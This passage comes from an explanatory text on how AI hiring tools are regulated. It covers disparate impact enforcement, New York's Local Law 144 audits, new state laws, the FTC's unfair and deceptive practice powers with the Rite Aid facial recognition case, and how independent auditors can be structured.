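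The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles workplace complaints, decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive its funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers themselves. In the private lawsuit against Workday, the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let the disparate impact claim go ahead.

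The change also affects New York's audits. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a bad ratio mattered mainly because someone might use it under another law, and one of the parties most likely to do so has now stepped back.

Some states have moved the other way. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. In Connecticut, from October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants when AI plays a substantial part in a decision, and courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias. An earlier version of the Connecticut bill would have made employers give rejected applicants the core reasons for the decision, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

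### Enforcing a company's own promises

Regulators can also use laws that never mention AI. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

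The FTC is relying on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The ban on deception can give a company's stated principles legal force. If a vendor tells customers its hiring software is unbiased, but its own tests show that the software overlooks capable women, the claim may be unlawful. This makes ethics washing riskier, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less or to make promises too vague to disprove.

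The ban on unfairness can apply to companies that have made no promises. In 2023 the FTC took action against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The agency said that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed and accused innocent customers, and that errors were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC did not need an AI law to act, but the system had run for about eight years before the company turned it off.

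Regulators can apply existing law without waiting for legislators, who may take years to agree. But how broad powers are used depends heavily on who holds them. A new administration can change what the FTC investigates without changing the statute, as the retreat from disparate impact shows. Companies also get less warning of what they must do than they would from a detailed rule.

### Law needs people who know what they are doing

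Even poorly enforced laws can change behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring software because of Local Law 144, although nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools for jobs elsewhere but not in the city. Whether applicants benefited depends on who screened them instead, since people can also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

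Deng and colleagues found that regulation also gives people inside companies an argument that managers listen to. A developer who asks for a month to fix a biased ranking has a stronger case if the company would otherwise be fined.

Outside audits can work well too, when the auditor doesn't depend on the company. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in an employer or vendor, but companies still choose and pay them. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment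 can't show which change mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than fairness. Still, a city could use the same arrangement to audit hiring software fairly cheaply.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend other changes, such as making employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. That would stop companies from quietly replacing an unfavorable result. Finding companies that never commission an audit would still require a regulator that can examine software and decide whether the law covers it. New York's department admitted that it had limited technical expertise, and the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of the experts in another city office.

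A more demanding law might also produce more paperwork without making hiring fairer, as Edelman found with American personnel procedures. The risk is greatest where a regulator can check only whether a document exists. Outsiders can at least dispute New York's impact ratios, but the ratios are based on whatever data the employer happened to collect.

The AI Act comes closer than Local Law 144 to requiring good judgement, because developers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. For the hiring software, the developer would have to write down why "stayed two years" should stand for "good employee". A careless developer could write that long service shows commitment and pass its own assessment. A developer who had talked to people with caring responsibilities would be more likely to see that the assumption was wrong.
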